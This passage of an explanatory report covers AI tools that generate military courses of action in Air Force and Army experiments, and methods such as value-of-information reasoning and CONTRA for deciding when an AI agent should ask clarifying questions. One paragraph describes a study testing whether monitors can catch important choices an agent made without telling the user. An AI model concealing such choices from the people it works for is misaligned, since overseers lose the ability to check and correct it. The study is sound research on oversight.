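The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, in 2025, the task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. A general told reporters that human staff produced three possible plans, which military planners call *courses of action*, in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

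In the official account *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, Henley (2025) also reports that two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a person would need five hours to check one tool's solutions to a single problem.

Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. The general warned that some of its plans would not work and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be true, since human plans contain errors too. But subtle errors are a problem for a commander who has to approve a plan quickly.

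According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people in the third experiment took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

The experiment's director gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and given them unfamiliar problems with about 20 pages of background to absorb. The company behind the best tool reformatted all of this material so its software could use it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Neither account explains how the evaluators decided which plans were viable, and a viable plan may still be far from the best one.

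When a commander sees several plans, the chance that all of them are viable falls quickly as the error rate rises. If errors are independent and 97% of plans are viable, there is a 91% chance that all three plans on a menu are viable. At 70%, the validity of one tool's recommendations in the second experiment before a possible correction, the chance is 34%. Someone therefore has to check the plans before the commander compares them.

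People also used the results as drafts. One officer in the third experiment described some of them as "80% solutions" that gave planners a starting point. The US Army has been developing a similar tool, COA-GPT, which gives a language model excerpts from military doctrine (Goecks and Waytowich, *COA-GPT*, 2024). *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes its use in a large exercise that July. Leaders could generate and compare options and draw on a shared map to show what they wanted. The article includes no figures on whether their plans or decisions improved.

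Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade used language models to analyse missions and write orders in a training exercise in April 2026, but left courses of action to its staff. Bell said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. This may have been a limit of the brigade's tools, since the Air Force's tools planned routes. The brigade still gained time to test plans in war games, because it sent out its first orders within half an hour.

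*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes showing commanders each plan's chance of success, expected damage and reliability. The system would also explain how it reached these estimates, in which phases the plan gains or loses an advantage, and what might need adjusting. This would help a commander edit a plan as well as choose one, but the system is only a design. The best way to display results is still unsettled, and *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) lists how to group them for a decision-maker among its open research questions.

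### Which questions are worth asking

An agent may still make important choices after someone has approved its plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring systems can find important choices that an agent did not show the user, including assumptions it made because the instructions were incomplete. The agent could prevent some surprises by asking about such choices in advance, but asking about all of them would recreate the problem with permission requests.

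The rule for deciding whether to wait for new flood maps also applies to deciding whether to ask the user a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value of Information* that an agent should ask only if the expected improvement in the result is worth more than the user's time and effort.

Suppose plan B's route crosses a cemetery, and there is a 20% chance the council would reject B for this reason. If the system goes ahead without asking, it may waste £500,000 on a detailed design. Asking is therefore worth 20% of £500,000, or £100,000, minus the cost of a few minutes of the council's time. The system may be even less sure which colour the council wants for the railings, with a 50% chance of guessing wrong. But if repainting them costs £200, the answer is worth only £100, which is too little to justify a debate.

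Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these values in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers set the penalty for each question themselves, but a real agent would have to estimate how much an interruption bothers the user.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that asking is also less useful when people can easily correct a mistake afterwards. They found that ordinary reasoning agents did not adapt their questions well, and asked fewer as they put more effort into reasoning. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a simple calculation can undervalue a question whose main benefit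 is to reveal a better one.

A more direct test is to try out the possible answers. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming. For each possible question, the system writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume another, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups reliably give different results.

The same test works for flood plans. At the values used above, C leads B by £1.4m before counting the cost of delay. If each year of building time costs the town £0.5m, C still leads by £0.4m. If it costs £1m, B leads by £0.6m. The system should ask about the cost of delay if £1m is a plausible answer, but it can skip the question if the cost is almost certainly below £0.5m.

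Fang and colleagues tested their method, CONTRA, on 499 programming tasks, 80 of which needed no clarification, with a limit of five questions per task. Averaged over four language models, 45% of the questions CONTRA asked were labelled necessary in the benchmark, and it found 38% of all the necessary questions. Simply telling the models to ask when needed gave 42% and 19%. CONTRA was clearly better, but it still missed more than half of the necessary questions, so a person who answers an agent's questions still needs to read its plan.

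The person must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that a request for "more details" is easy to answer but gives the agent little guidance, while a highly technical question may be beyond most users. Councillors can say how much they care about a cemetery, but an engineer should choose the grade of concrete. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that when several tasks need the same person's attention, an agent can reduce the demand on that person by first searching for the answer itself, and can continue other work while it waits for a reply.

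Separate questions can also produce answers that conflict. The council might set a limit of £40m in one answer and a minimum of 700 homes in another, even though no plan satisfies both. Aporia treats decisions as mostly independent, and its designers expect it to suit small additions to a website better than software whose parts depend closely on one another. A flood plan is more like that kind of software. The council could first answer the few questions that would change the plan, but it should still vote on the complete plan after seeing its cost and results.
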